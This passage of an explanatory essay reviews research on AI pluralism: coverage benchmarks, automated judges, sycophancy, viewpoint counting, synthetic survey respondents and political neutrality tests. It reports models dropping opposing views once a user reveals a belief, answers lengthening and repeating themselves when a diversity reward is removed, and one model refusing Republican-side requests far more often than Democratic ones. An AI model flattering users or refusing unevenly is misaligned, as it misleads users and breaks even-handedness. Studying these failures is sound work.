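Models often missed the most popular view. Representing only the largest group on every question would give a weighted score of 0.524, and only DeepSeek V3 scored higher. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people who share a view don't always agree on whether an answer represents it, which makes it harder for a large group's average to reach 4. Some of the shortfall may therefore come from the strict threshold rather than from anything the models left out.

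No single model leads on every type of question. On the political questions, o4-mini came first with 0.358 and DeepSeek V3 came last with 0.219. On the other 45 questions, DeepSeek V3 came first with 0.492 and o4-mini came second to last with 0.395. The overall ranking would therefore be of little help to a city choosing a system to summarise policy disputes.

### The automated judge

Recruiting a thousand people for every new model is expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict the ratings on the 15 political questions. They gave it what each person had written and that person's ratings of the other models' answers. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the human and predicted scores.

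That figure overstates the judge's accuracy. The researchers replaced the human ratings of one model at a time with the judge's predictions, kept the human ratings of the other seven, and averaged the eight correlations. If all eight models are ranked by their predicted scores, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26. The main reason is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the judge ranked first and people ranked seventh. Without it, the correlation is about 0.68. For individual ratings, the judge's predictions correlated at 0.66 with the real ones, hardly better than the 0.64 from averaging the same person's other ratings.

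The judge also scored three models from the second half of 2025 on the political questions: 0.348 for Grok-4, 0.327 for GPT-5.1 and 0.188 for Gemini 3 Pro. These models are now old too, and the scores are rough estimates, but the results give some reason to doubt that coverage rises automatically as models become more capable.

### Why neutral answers can have low coverage

Covering many views may not make an answer look neutral. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had earlier asked people whether models' answers favoured Democrats or Republicans, and seven models and 15 questions appear in both studies. The models with higher coverage tended to look less neutral (a correlation of −0.41). With only seven models, this could easily be chance, but there are good reasons to think that coverage and neutrality are different things.

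The balanced approach in Llama 4 Maverick's answer about carbon, for example, sounds neutral because it favours neither party, but it is a position of its own, and only three of the 60 people held it. A refusal to answer would also be neutral but would represent nobody. Conversely, if four of a question's six viewpoints favour some kind of regulation, an answer that covers all six will spend most of its words on regulation, and readers may think it favours regulation.

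Coverage also differs from equal treatment, especially when researchers measure coverage by counting mentions instead of asking people whether they feel represented. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) adapted the coverage score to medical cases with two possible recommendations. Models scored 0.86 for mentioning the values behind both choices but 0.61 for giving them balanced emphasis, perhaps because they wrote more about the values that supported their own recommendation. A summary for the invented council could likewise mention everyone but give the ban four paragraphs and the wood-heating households one clause.

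### Counting viewpoints

Calculating coverage requires dividing by the number of viewpoints, so the result can't be more reliable than that count. In *PERSPECTRA*, Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) tested how well models and people count viewpoints. They took 762 opinions on 100 topics from the debating website Kialo and had GPT-4o rewrite each five times in the style of a Reddit comment. They then joined several rewrites into one passage and asked how many different opinions it contained.

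People counted the distinct opinions in a passage exactly right 44.0 per cent of the time, and QwQ-32B, the best of 12 models, did so 36.2 per cent of the time. People were off by 1.01 opinions on average and GPT-4o-mini by 0.94, so neither counts them dependably. On the 47 passages that every model got wrong, 71.5 per cent of the wrong answers were too high. Models often counted different wordings of one opinion as separate opinions. The passages were artificial, and the models are now old.

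Mistakenly splitting one viewpoint into two can raise a coverage score. Suppose a program splits the hypothetical clean-air group's view into "protect people's lungs" and "protect children with asthma". The program then counts four viewpoints in the city instead of three, and the same reply that leaves out the wish for no change has a coverage of 3/4 instead of 2/3.

Models can also misread which side a view supports. When Nie and colleagues asked which side a passage favoured, there were 34 passages that every model got wrong. In 20 of those, the writer conceded a point to the other side before arguing against it. A model could count a resident who writes "Smoke is unpleasant, of course, but my family needs the stove" as a supporter of a ban.

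### When the user reveals a belief

Most of OvertonBench's questions don't include the user's opinion, but people often mention their own when they ask for other views. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond in such cases in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*. Their method, PLURALEVAL, splits the comments in a Reddit discussion into single claims, groups the claims that make the same point, and checks how many groups a model's answer covers. They applied it to about 1,200 discussions of economics, politics and personal conflicts.

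The models covered fewer viewpoints once the prompt revealed the user's belief, and they left out views opposed to it. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of models to give answers that users want to hear. It also made GPT-4.1 worse at identifying which of two opinions had more votes on a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Its accuracy fell from 77.4 to 71.2 per cent when the prompt included a belief.

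Reddit's users are not typical of the public, and a model did the matching. In a check of 100 matches, Mundada and colleagues found that the model agreed with human raters 80 per cent of the time and that most of its mistakes were counting a related but different view as a match. The coverage scores are therefore probably too high. The researchers argue that this leniency affects every model alike, so the comparisons are still sound. That is plausible but hard to confirm from only 100 matches.

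In the invented city, a member of the clean-air group might say she supports the ban and then hear mostly arguments for it, while a man who heats with wood hears mostly arguments against it. An auditor who read all the replies together could easily miss this loss of coverage, because every position would be well represented. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) criticizes any measure based only on a model's answers as a whole, since each user may just hear their own belief repeated.

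Training may help. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a method that made a model less sycophantic on four datasets. One dataset contains two accounts of each personal conflict, one from each side, and the trained model was the least likely to tell both narrators they were in the right. But this experiment measured verdicts about personal behaviour, so it doesn't show that the method restores missing views on policy.

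### Training models to cover more views

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, rewarded models for coverage directly. Their method has four steps.

1. Collect situations that each come with at least five different perspectives. A language model wrote the perspectives, and people reviewed them.
2. Teach the model to answer in two parts, a list of perspectives and then a readable summary.
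3. Have the model write several answers to each prompt. A program pairs each perspective in an answer with at most one perspective in the collection. Coverage is the share of the collection's perspectives that find a partner.
4. Give each answer up to 1.5 points for coverage, up to 0.3 for perspectives that differ from one another, and up to 0.2 for format. Then adjust the model so that answers with above-average scores become more likely.

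The points for distinct perspectives keep the model from earning credit by padding its answers. When the researchers removed these points, the model's answers kept getting longer as training went on, and more of the perspectives repeated one another. The strict pairing also stops one broad sentence from earning credit for several perspectives.

The researchers used their own test, which automatically scores answers out of 100 on how well they match the collected perspectives. The small model Qwen3-8B scored 27.3 when prompted for several perspectives. After training, it scored 47.2 without being asked for them. GPT-5.4, a much larger model from 2026, scored 39.2 when asked for several perspectives.

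Training improved Qwen3-8B's score by 73 per cent on the researchers' own test, but by 27 per cent on an adapted version of OvertonBench, from 0.337 to 0.428. GPT-5.4 scored 0.441 on the adapted version. Those OvertonBench scores use ratings predicted by Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the models of early 2025 scored 0.35 to 0.41 with ratings from people. The results therefore don't show that the trained Qwen3-8B or GPT-5.4 beats the earlier models.

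The collection of perspectives is another limitation because it falls short of the human evidence that Wu and Bodhwani ask for. Human reviewers partly provide that evidence, but a reviewer can find a perspective sensible without knowing whether anyone holds it. Fu and colleagues also acknowledge that the collection may favour the values of majority groups. A model trained this way might learn to list the considerations another model would list very well, and still miss what the wood-heating households would say.

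### The problem of false balance

Coverage is meant to include only reasonable views. The main objection to it as a goal is that some views don't deserve a place, because an answer that presents a false claim as equal to a well-supported one misleads readers. This objection applies only if the test of reasonableness is too weak to exclude such claims.

OvertonBench's test is weak, since a single participant can create a viewpoint. On its question about gay conversion therapy, two of the 13 groups contained 82 per cent of the participants, which implies that the other 11 groups had one person each. Some of those 11 views may be thoughtful and others plainly false, but each counts as much in the unweighted score as the largest group's view.

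Four tests might do better, and two claims from the invented city help compare them. Suppose 25 of the 100 residents falsely believe that wood smoke can't damage anyone's lungs because it is natural. Another four say that a ban would cause fuel poverty, meaning that some households couldn't afford to keep warm, and that the city should buy those households new heaters before imposing a ban.

| Test of reasonableness | Smoke claim (25 residents) | Fuel-poverty claim (4 residents) |
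|---|---|---|
| At least 10 per cent of residents hold it | Passes | Fails |
| Somebody can defend it by argument | Passes, unless the standard is high | Passes |
| It is consistent with the evidence | Fails | Passes, unless the test demands a local study |
| It is compatible with other people's basic rights | Passes | Passes |

Popularity gives the wrong result for both claims. A claim's popularity also depends on the reference population. If the four residents who raise fuel poverty all heat with wood, they are 4 per cent of the city but 13 per cent of the wood-heating households, so their claim would be common enough to include in a summary of that group's views.

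The test of argument is hard to set at the right level. A resident might say that people have burned wood for thousands of years and plenty lived to old age. That is a bad argument, but a language model could quickly write one that sounds better. A higher standard would need someone to judge the arguments and would favour groups that write well, such as the installers' association, over households that send two lines. However, the test can admit a good idea before many people have heard of it.

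Checking claims for consistency with the evidence handles the smoke claim correctly, but it can't choose between values. No measurement contradicts the view that cheap heating matters more than a neighbour's cough, or the opposite view. Requiring positive evidence would also make the test unfair. If nobody has surveyed heating costs in the city, the fuel-poverty claim would fail because the people it concerns are too poor to commission a study.

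Basic rights set only an outer limit on which views count as reasonable. They would exclude a proposal to let inspectors search homes for stoves without a warrant, but not a mistaken belief about smoke, which violates nobody's rights. People could also misuse the test to exclude views they oppose by stretching the list of rights. A right to perfectly clean air would exclude the wish for no change, and a right to heat your home however you like would exclude the ban.

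Sorensen and colleagues' definition counts an answer as reasonable if it is either supported by evidence or popular, so the smoke claim qualifies on popularity alone.

### Separating facts from values

No single test works well, partly because people's statements mix facts with values. It is better to separate the two. A reply should treat factual claims according to the evidence. It should include a view about what matters or what the city should do if the view respects basic rights and either someone affected holds it or there is a good argument for it.

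The reply could then report that 25 residents believe wood smoke is harmless, and say that they are wrong. It would still give their position on the ban and any other reasons for it. Including them is more useful to the council than leaving them out, since it suggests that better information might change some minds. The fuel-poverty claim also combines a factual question with a question of values. The reply should say how good the evidence is that some households couldn't afford another heater. Four supporters are enough to include the view that the city should pay first, especially when the households concerned have so much at stake.

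Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, make a similar distinction when they choose questions for a study of neutrality. For instance, they ask whether people favour carbon taxes, not whether climate change is happening.

This answers the objection for claims that are clearly false, but some factual claims are disputed. *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?* tested four models on 1,139 such claims from Wikidata, where the right answer can depend on which sources and authorities a reader accepts. None reliably acknowledged the disputes. If specialists disagree about how much of the invented city's smoke comes from stoves, a reply that gives one confident figure misleads the council as badly as false balance would. The reply should give the range of estimates and explain why they differ.

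Some evidence also suggests that models don't readily adopt false balance. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), three models answered users who were sceptical about science, and none moved towards treating both sides as equal. One, a Llama model, roughly tripled its use of language asserting a scientific consensus. That would suit a reply to the resident who thinks smoke is harmless, but it would be a mistake in a reply to someone who doubts a disputed estimate.

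### Length and popularity

Stray and colleagues object that the OvertonBench score always improves as an answer adds perspectives, even though this makes the answer longer and harder to read, and including one group's view may put another group off. This is true of the formula if people's ratings stay the same. But OvertonBench's participants rated whole answers, so a long list could lower their ratings, and the answer could then stop representing some groups it had represented before. The stronger objection is that raters who want to see their own view represented have no particular reason to mark an answer down for being tedious.

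OvertonBench's question about firing government workers had 19 groups. An answer that gave each group a sentence would be poor because most of the sentences would describe small variations. A system can save space by grouping views that lead to the same action and mentioning variations only where they would change the decision. For the stove ban, that means three main positions, plus the demand that the city pay for heaters, because the council could accept that demand and still choose either the ban or the phase-out. The system can offer the rest if the reader asks.

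If a good survey shows how common each view is, the figures are worth including. Three paragraphs of equal length suggest three camps of equal size, which is nearly right for the invented city but would be badly wrong for the carbon question, where the groups had 49, 3 and 8 members. But popularity isn't evidence that a view is correct, and some readers will treat it as if it were, so the answer should report the number of supporters separately from the strength of the evidence.

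A model shouldn't guess how common a view is without a survey. GPT-4.1 picked the less popular of two opinions almost a quarter of the time, even when it had no information about the user's beliefs. Counts of letters or public comments can't replace a survey, because campaigns produce so many of them. When a model gives a figure, it should also say which population the figure describes and what question people answered. The four residents who raised fuel poverty are only the ones who thought to mention it, and a ban could leave many more households cold.

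## Speaking for a group and matching a population

A model can stand in for people by speaking for one group, as steerable pluralism requires, or by matching the spread of answers in a population, as distributional pluralism requires. Researchers often combine the two. They use persona prompting to create hundreds of simulated respondents, each with traits such as age, income and religion, and count the answers as if people had given them. When the prompt describes one real person and includes some of that person's past answers, they call the simulated respondent a digital twin.

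Companies already sell panels of simulated respondents. If these panels were accurate, the invented city could learn in an afternoon what its residents thought of a stove ban, without asking any of them.

### Measuring the distance from real answers

A common measure of how far a model's answers are from a population's is total variation distance. If P(y) is the model's share for answer y and Q(y) is the population's share, the distance is

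½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|,

or half the sum of the gaps. Suppose simulated residents of the invented city split 50, 30 and 20 per cent between the ban, the phase-out and no change, when the real split is 36, 33 and 31. The gaps are 14, 3 and 11, which add up to 28, so the distance is 14 percentage points. To match the city, 14 of every 100 simulated residents would have to drop the ban, three in favour of the phase-out and 11 in favour of no change.

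Even random guessing can produce a short distance. Because the city is split almost evenly among the three options, a program that picked one at random would be less than three points off on average. Researchers therefore need to compare a model with a simple alternative like this one.

The distance also doesn't depend on who gave which answer. A system could assign every resident, even the keenest clean-air campaigner, a 36 per cent chance of wanting the ban, a 33 per cent chance of wanting the phase-out and a 31 per cent chance of wanting no change, and its distance from the city would be zero. The Brier score avoids this problem by scoring the prediction for each person separately. It sets the answer the person gave to 1 and the others to 0, then adds up the squared differences between these values and the predicted chances. A prediction made with complete certainty scores 0 if right and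 2 if wrong. The system that treats everybody alike would average about 0.67.

### Errors that averages hide

The earlier stove simulation that swapped two groups' answers still got the city's totals wrong by five points. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical case in which the totals are exactly right. Two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, and 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other say yes. A model reverses these figures. Half the population says yes in both the real and simulated results, so the overall distance is zero, but the distance within each group is 60 points.

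Even when the distance between a model's prediction and a group's answers is short, the model can leave out an answer entirely. In another of their examples, a group splits 70, 20 and 10 per cent between three answers, and a model predicts 70, 30 and 0. The distance is only 10 points, but the model leaves out the answer that one person in ten gave.

To test whether a persona helps, Wu and Bodhwani suggest measuring the distance to the group's real answers with and without it. Of the 20 invented residents with lung disease, 60 per cent want the ban and 40 per cent want no change. A model without a persona that gives 36 per cent for the ban, 33 per cent for the phase-out and 31 per cent for no change is 33 points away from them. Told to answer as someone with lung disease, it might give 95 per cent for the ban and 5 per cent for the phase-out, which is 40 points away. The persona would then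 have made the answers worse by replacing these residents with a stereotype of ill people, which leaves out everyone who is ill and also depends on a stove.

Checking each group separately requires enough real people in each group. If the 100 residents were a random sample from a much larger city, the 36 per cent for the ban would have a margin of error of about 9 points either way. For the 20 people with lung disease, the margin on their 60 per cent would be about 21 points, and even a model that gave the true figure would look about 9 points off on average, by chance. Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting the size of each group. They also allow researchers to steady a small group's estimate with data from larger groups, if the researchers state their assumptions about how similar the groups are.

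Simulating more people doesn't solve this problem. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) points out that simulated answers involve no sampling and no real respondents. A program could simulate 10,000 answers from people with lung disease, and a textbook formula would give them a margin of error of one percentage point. But that margin would describe only how consistently the model answers, and its answers could still be wrong.

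### Early results and the flattening of groups

The idea of a "silicon sample" dates from 2023. According to *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), Argyle and colleagues showed that prompts containing demographic details could reproduce broad patterns in American political surveys. Also in 2023, Santurkar and colleagues used OpinionQA, a test based on the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans, and found that models' answers matched the views of some demographic groups better than others. GlobalOpinionQA, by Durmus and colleagues, supplied similar data for national populations. Researchers could use these datasets to compare a persona's answers with those of the real group.

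Another problem is that simulated answers can vary too little. In *Synthetic replacements for human survey data*, Bisbee (2024) had ChatGPT adopt personas and rate how warmly it felt towards 11 social and political groups. The average ratings were close to those in a major American election survey, but the simulated ratings varied less than the real ones. A council that relied on such answers could conclude that residents hold moderate views when they are bitterly divided.

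In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) asked four models to answer questions from the perspective of 16 identities, such as a Black woman or a person with impaired vision. They collected 100 answers for each identity and question. They also recruited 3,200 people, some to write as members of a group and others to imitate a group they didn't belong to.

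For several identities, the models' answers resembled outsiders' imitations of group members more than the members' own answers. This pattern appeared in 23 of 24 comparisons when the question was what it is like to be a White person in America, and in 18 when it was about being a person with impaired vision. Asked about immigration as someone with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote about not being able to see the crowds at the border, though people with impaired vision have opinions on immigration that are unrelated to their sight. The pattern disappeared when the task was to judge whether a message was toxic, because identity made little difference to anyone's answers there.

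Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson suggest that the cause is the text models learn from. People seldom state their identity when they write, so a phrase such as "a blind person" is often written by someone who is not blind. Replacing "Black man" or "Black woman" with a name common in that group usually brought the models' answers closer to those of group members, which fits this explanation.

The models also made the members of each group too alike. The researchers placed each answer on a five-point scale, and GPT-4's 100 answers typically covered only three points. Raising the temperature, which makes the model's choice of words more random, didn't restore the missing variety. By the time GPT-4's vocabulary was as varied as people's, its sentences no longer made sense. All four models are from 2023 or earlier, so the figures are out of date, but the proposed causes could still affect newer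 models.

The training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot may add to the flattening. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) compared five answers from Llama 2 before and after this training on each of 434 questions about controversial topics. The overlap in wording between answers roughly doubled, from 0.17 to 0.36. Before training, most answers took one side, while the trained model mostly presented both. Presenting both sides makes each answer a better summary, but five such answers poorly represent five people who disagree.

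### Digital twins in 2026

Digital twins should help with stereotypes, because the model has more information about each person than a label provides. Early results were encouraging. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes a project that used interviews to create twins of over 1,000 people. It reported an accuracy of 85 per cent on a major American survey, relative to how well people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

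A larger set of tests had less favourable results. In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) had 14 models answer 63 questions about economic inequality for 1,000 members of a Pew panel. Eleven of the models also answered 27 questions about national identity for 1,513 Americans. Each prompt included eight of the person's other answers, and some also included 15 details such as age, income and religion. As a benchmark, the researchers fitted an ordinary statistical model to other people's answers to the same question.

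With the eight answers alone, the 11 models' results were 22 to 51 points away from the surveyed population, compared with about two points for the statistical model. Adding the personal record improved the typical model by less than one point. The statistical model's accuracy shows that the information in the prompts could have supported much better predictions, although the comparison is somewhat unfair because the statistical model needs real answers to the question it predicts.

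The record helped most in reproducing differences between groups. On the Pew questions, the typical model reproduced 23 per cent of the real differences without the record and 42 per cent with it, while the statistical model reproduced 82 per cent. The best of the 14 models reproduced about 60 per cent.

To find out where these differences came from, Wang, Shan and Ku gave the models one person's answers with a different person's record. If the models relied on the answers, the simulated groups should still have differed roughly as the real ones did, but mostly they didn't. In reality, people with incomes of at least $100,000 were 45 points more likely than those earning $30,000 to $50,000 to own investments outside a retirement account. With the mixed-up prompts, the gap was 51 points when responses were grouped by the income stated in the prompt, and two points when they were grouped by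 the real income of the person who gave the answers. The typical model responded according to the stated group and made very little use of the person's own answers.

Labels work better for questions about people's circumstances than for questions about their attitudes, which a simulation has to get right on a contested policy question. With the correct record, the typical model reproduced 76 per cent of group differences in circumstances, such as debts and savings, but only 22 per cent of those in attitudes, such as what the government should do about inequality. The statistical model reproduced 92 and 77 per cent, respectively. Catholics in the survey were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that providing an adequate retirement income isn't the federal government's responsibility, but seven of 11 models predicted that atheists would be more likely to say so.

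Wang, Shan and Ku found that models mostly shrink the differences between groups. The Pew Research Center also built digital twins of its panellists, and its results seem to conflict with that finding. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that Pew's twins tended to exaggerate the differences between groups and made some opinions look almost universal.

Both results could come from models relying too much on labels. Suchecki and Florès argue that models' answers follow what a profile suggests much more closely than the answers of real people with that profile do. A model that does this will exaggerate differences it strongly associates with a label and miss others. Party may be the strongest label, since Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) found that models relied heavily on partisan stereotypes and much less on other characteristics.

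How researchers collect the answers can matter too. Suppose a model gives each tenant in the invented city a 60 per cent chance of favouring the ban and each homeowner a 40 per cent chance. Averaging these chances gives a 20-point gap in support between the two groups. Taking only each person's most likely answer widens the gap to 100 points, because every simulated tenant then favours the ban and every simulated homeowner opposes it.

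### Similar accuracy, different reasons

A model can give the same answers as a group for different reasons. In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) estimated how much weight organisations gave each fact of a case, based on their past decisions. They did the same for language models deciding the same cases, then compared the two sets of weights using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the weights are in the same proportions, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite.

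On 1,000 fair-trial cases from the European Court of Human Rights, ten models scored from −0.21 to 0.84 on how closely their weighing of the facts matched the court's. Models that matched it more closely also predicted the court's decisions better, with a correlation of 0.85. Some of the models that had matched it least improved greatly when told what the court gave weight to.

In a test of credit decisions, five models judged 600 past German loan applicants, half of whom the lender had rated as good risks. DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5 per cent of the applicants and GPT-5.4-mini approved 68 per cent, but their accuracy was similar, at 52.5 and 48.3 per cent. Because half the applicants were rated good, approving everyone or no one would have been right 50 per cent of the time, so these two models did no better than chance. The example still shows that similar accuracy scores can conceal large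 differences in how models treat people.

It also shows that a faithful copy isn't always desirable. The lender had given weight to applicants' sex and to whether they were foreign workers. The models relied on these factors less, and changed little when told about the lender's policy. A bank that wants to obey anti-discrimination law should prefer this to a faithful copy.

In the invented city, a simulation that got every vote right could still mislead the council if it got the reasons wrong. Suppose simulated wood-heating households oppose the ban because they dislike regulation, while the real ones oppose it because they can't afford another heater. The council might then spend money on a campaign promoting regulation instead of on heaters.

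### Replacing consultation

A council might argue that it consults residents only to learn what they think, so an accurate simulation would do the same job more cheaply. A simulation would also include people who never attend hearings. This argument holds only if simulations are accurate on the question the council is asking, including for the smaller groups affected.

New questions are a hard test because a model may repeat the published results of old ones. Morris, Leff and Enns report in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that one simulation came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but was up to 12.8 points off on newer or less prominent questions. Their company, Verasight, sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in this result.

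Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, tested a model on survey answers it could not have memorized. They built a digital twin of each of 1,271 people who had taken a 2025 survey of Baltimore and the surrounding county, using each person's profile and answers to 258 questions. GPT-4.1 then answered 22 questions that were new in the 2026 survey, and the researchers registered its predictions before anyone took that survey. Later, 1,161 residents answered the questions.

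The table shows how well the twins ranked the questions, where 1 is a perfect match. The last column shows how well one random half of the real respondents predicted the other half's ranking, which is a rough guide to the highest realistic score.

| What the questions were ranked by | Digital twins | Half the real sample |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| How much answers varied | 0.31 | 0.92 |
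| Gap between city and county residents | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gap between Black and White residents | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Gap between full-time workers and unemployed people | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Gap between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 |

These are good results for questions nobody had answered before, given that two simple forecasts from the 2025 answers reached only about 0.2 on the average answer. The failure on ideology is partly excusable, because conservatives and liberals hardly differed on most of these questions, which were about everyday matters such as local shops and travel. But a correct ranking does not guarantee accurate percentages. The twins predicted that 64 per cent of residents had opened a window in the past day, when the real figure was 37.5 per cent. An error that large could reverse the result of many votes.

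Simulations are less accurate for the people consultation most needs to reach. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reports that Pew's AI twins estimated public opinion poorly overall and made especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, tested two models on more than 70,000 answers from Americans. Adding personas did not clearly improve the results overall. Results for most questions barely changed, and the declines disproportionately affected a few questions and underrepresented groups. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) adds that personas perform poorly on rare answers, which are often the ones that matter most for understanding a minority.

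A stove ban combines these difficulties because the question is local and new, the answers depend on attitudes, and the council most needs to hear from a minority that publishes little. Simulated residents are not yet accurate enough to replace real ones.

### Prediction and representation

Even if models improved enough to predict correctly how each of the invented city's 100 residents would answer the council's question about stoves, the council would know only their first choices. Residents would have had no chance to say that the question was a bad one, or to propose that the city buy heaters for poor households before banning anything. A better simulation could predict those suggestions too, but residents would still be unable to correct its mistakes about them or change their minds after hearing their neighbours.

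Representing a group also involves having some authority to speak for it. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson connect simulated respondents with a history of outsiders speaking for marginalised people. For example, parents and carers of autistic people have often pressed for medical treatment, while autistic people wanted accommodations and less stigma. Part of the carers' mistake was mispredicting what autistic people wanted, which a perfect simulation wouldn't do. But predicting a person's vote correctly doesn't give anyone the right to cast it. An AI agent that deliberates on a person's behalf faces the same problem, unless the person has chosen the agent and can overrule it.

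The Pew Research Center takes a similar view of polling. It accepts that AI may get better at imitating people's answers, but says the point of a poll is to ask real people. In *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*, Deane (2026) confirms that Pew doesn't use AI to create or model public opinion in its survey results.

A defender of simulation can reply that ordinary polls also leave out nearly everyone. If a city of a million people surveys 1,000, strangers' answers stand in for those of the other 999,000. This is a fair argument against treating a poll as full consultation. But the 1,000 are real residents whose answers can surprise the pollster, and random selection gives every resident a known chance of being surveyed.

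The stronger reply is that real consultations are often unrepresentative. The wood-heating households in the invented example may not turn up to a hearing, so a rough guess at their views could be better than having none. That is a good reason to simulate them before the hearing, notice that they are missing, and ask them, but not to record the guess as their testimony.

### Uses in early drafting

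The best argument for simulated respondents is that they can help people prepare a consultation. Bafna and colleagues propose using them to choose between draft survey questions, since questionnaire space is limited and testing questions on people is expensive. Their twins ranked average answers fairly well, so a simulation could help spot questions whose answers would cluster at the top or bottom of the scale. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson also accept simulation more readily when it supplements human participants, as in a pilot study, or when taking part would expose people to distressing material.

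Errors can still do harm at this stage, but less, because people supply the final answers. The answers from Bafna and colleagues' twins varied less than real people's and were a poor guide to how the questions ranked by variation in real answers. Training the model on an earlier year's survey improved that ranking, from 0.31 to about 0.44. A council that dropped every question on which simulated residents agreed might drop one on which real residents were divided.

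Drafters can also use personas to look for objections they have overlooked. This may help only modestly, since personas in DOCKET changed the stance models took far more than the claims they made. Drafters who only want a wide range of ideas may not need demographic labels. In Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson's tests, random personal details, such as a favourite meal or a cat's name, usually produced more varied answers than race, gender or age did, without inviting stereotypes.

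Digital twins carry a privacy risk that invented personas avoid. In the Pew sample that Wang, Shan and Ku used, four demographic details singled out 0.1 per cent of people and eight survey answers singled out 18 per cent, but all twelve together singled out 90 per cent. A city that put residents' records into a company's chatbot would give the company data that could identify most of them.

Before relying on a simulation, a city can test it on questions that residents have already answered and count how many differences between groups it reproduces, misses and reverses. Wang, Shan and Ku recommend this kind of check, including a run with the demographic records swapped. They also point to statistical methods that correct a model's predictions using a small number of real answers to the new question. The city would need to ask enough wood-heating households, because it can't use the clean-air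 group's answers to find where the model is wrong about those households.

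## Political neutrality as approval from opposing sides

A resident of the invented city who asks a chatbot about the stove ban may just want an answer from a system that isn't on anybody's side, rather than one that speaks for a group or simulates her neighbours. Neutrality can mean at least five things, and a system can be neutral in one sense but not in another.

| Meaning of neutrality | A neutral reply about stoves | Weakness |
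|---|---|---|
| Refusing to answer | The system declines to discuss the ban | Nobody learns anything |
| Hiding its opinion | It explains the options without recommending one | Its choice of facts can still favour a side |
| Treating mirrored requests alike | It writes equally good speeches for and against the ban | It may still lean when a user asks an open question |
| Standing midway between the parties | It recommends the phase-out | The middle is also a position, and it moves when a party moves |
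| Winning equal approval from both sides | Supporters and opponents of the ban rate its answer equally highly | People may approve of an answer because it flatters them |

Refusing is neutral only if the system refuses both sides equally often. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna declined a request for an email involving a Republican neighbour in seven of ten attempts, but declined the Democratic version in only one of ten.

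*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) argues that it would be a mistake to adopt the more demanding standard that a system should have no influence on anyone's views. Developers could train a model to leave people's voting intentions unchanged, but the model would then have to prevent people from changing their minds for good reasons as well as bad ones. If a resident wrongly believed that wood smoke was harmless, the model would have to keep the medical evidence from him.

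Stray also describes an early 2024 experiment by Potter and colleagues in which talking to chatbots moved people's voting intentions towards Joe Biden by up to two percentage points. The models had instructions to share their "own subjective thoughts" but not to persuade. Stray doesn't count the shift itself as proof of bias, because it matters whether good arguments or manipulation caused it.

### Mirrored requests

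In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a test of whether models treat a request alike when it is made from opposite political sides. For the invented city, a pair of prompts might ask for one essay on why the stove ban is right and another on why it is wrong. eWeek's *Anthropic* reports that the test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics and that AI models grade the answers. The graders check whether the two answers are equally good, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the tested model refuses to help.

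According to eWeek, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* places GPT-5 and Llama 4 below the two Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, including its own, though it ranked two competitors above itself.

As a check on Claude's grading, Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts. *Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers when one only said that the issue is complex and that people disagree. Claude marked such pairs down because that answer didn't do what the user had asked. A grader that accepts such a pair treats something close to a polite refusal as neutral.

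In October 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 99 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to The Stochastic Parrot, which found no statement of how many mirrored pairs the company had used or which model had graded them. The site also ran 36 pairs of its own. Two models from other companies judged Sonnet 5.5 even-handed on 35 or 36 of them and Haiku 5.5 on 34 or 35. With so few pairs, the true rates could be as low as 82 per cent. Still, newer Claude models seem to pass this kind of test easily, and when three models score 99 per cent, the test can show little further improvement.

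A high score doesn't guarantee neutrality on open questions. A system could write excellent speeches for both the clean-air group and the wood-heating households and still recommend the ban to everyone who asks what the city should do. Treating requests alike can also create false balance when the evidence favours one side.

### The middle of Swedish politics

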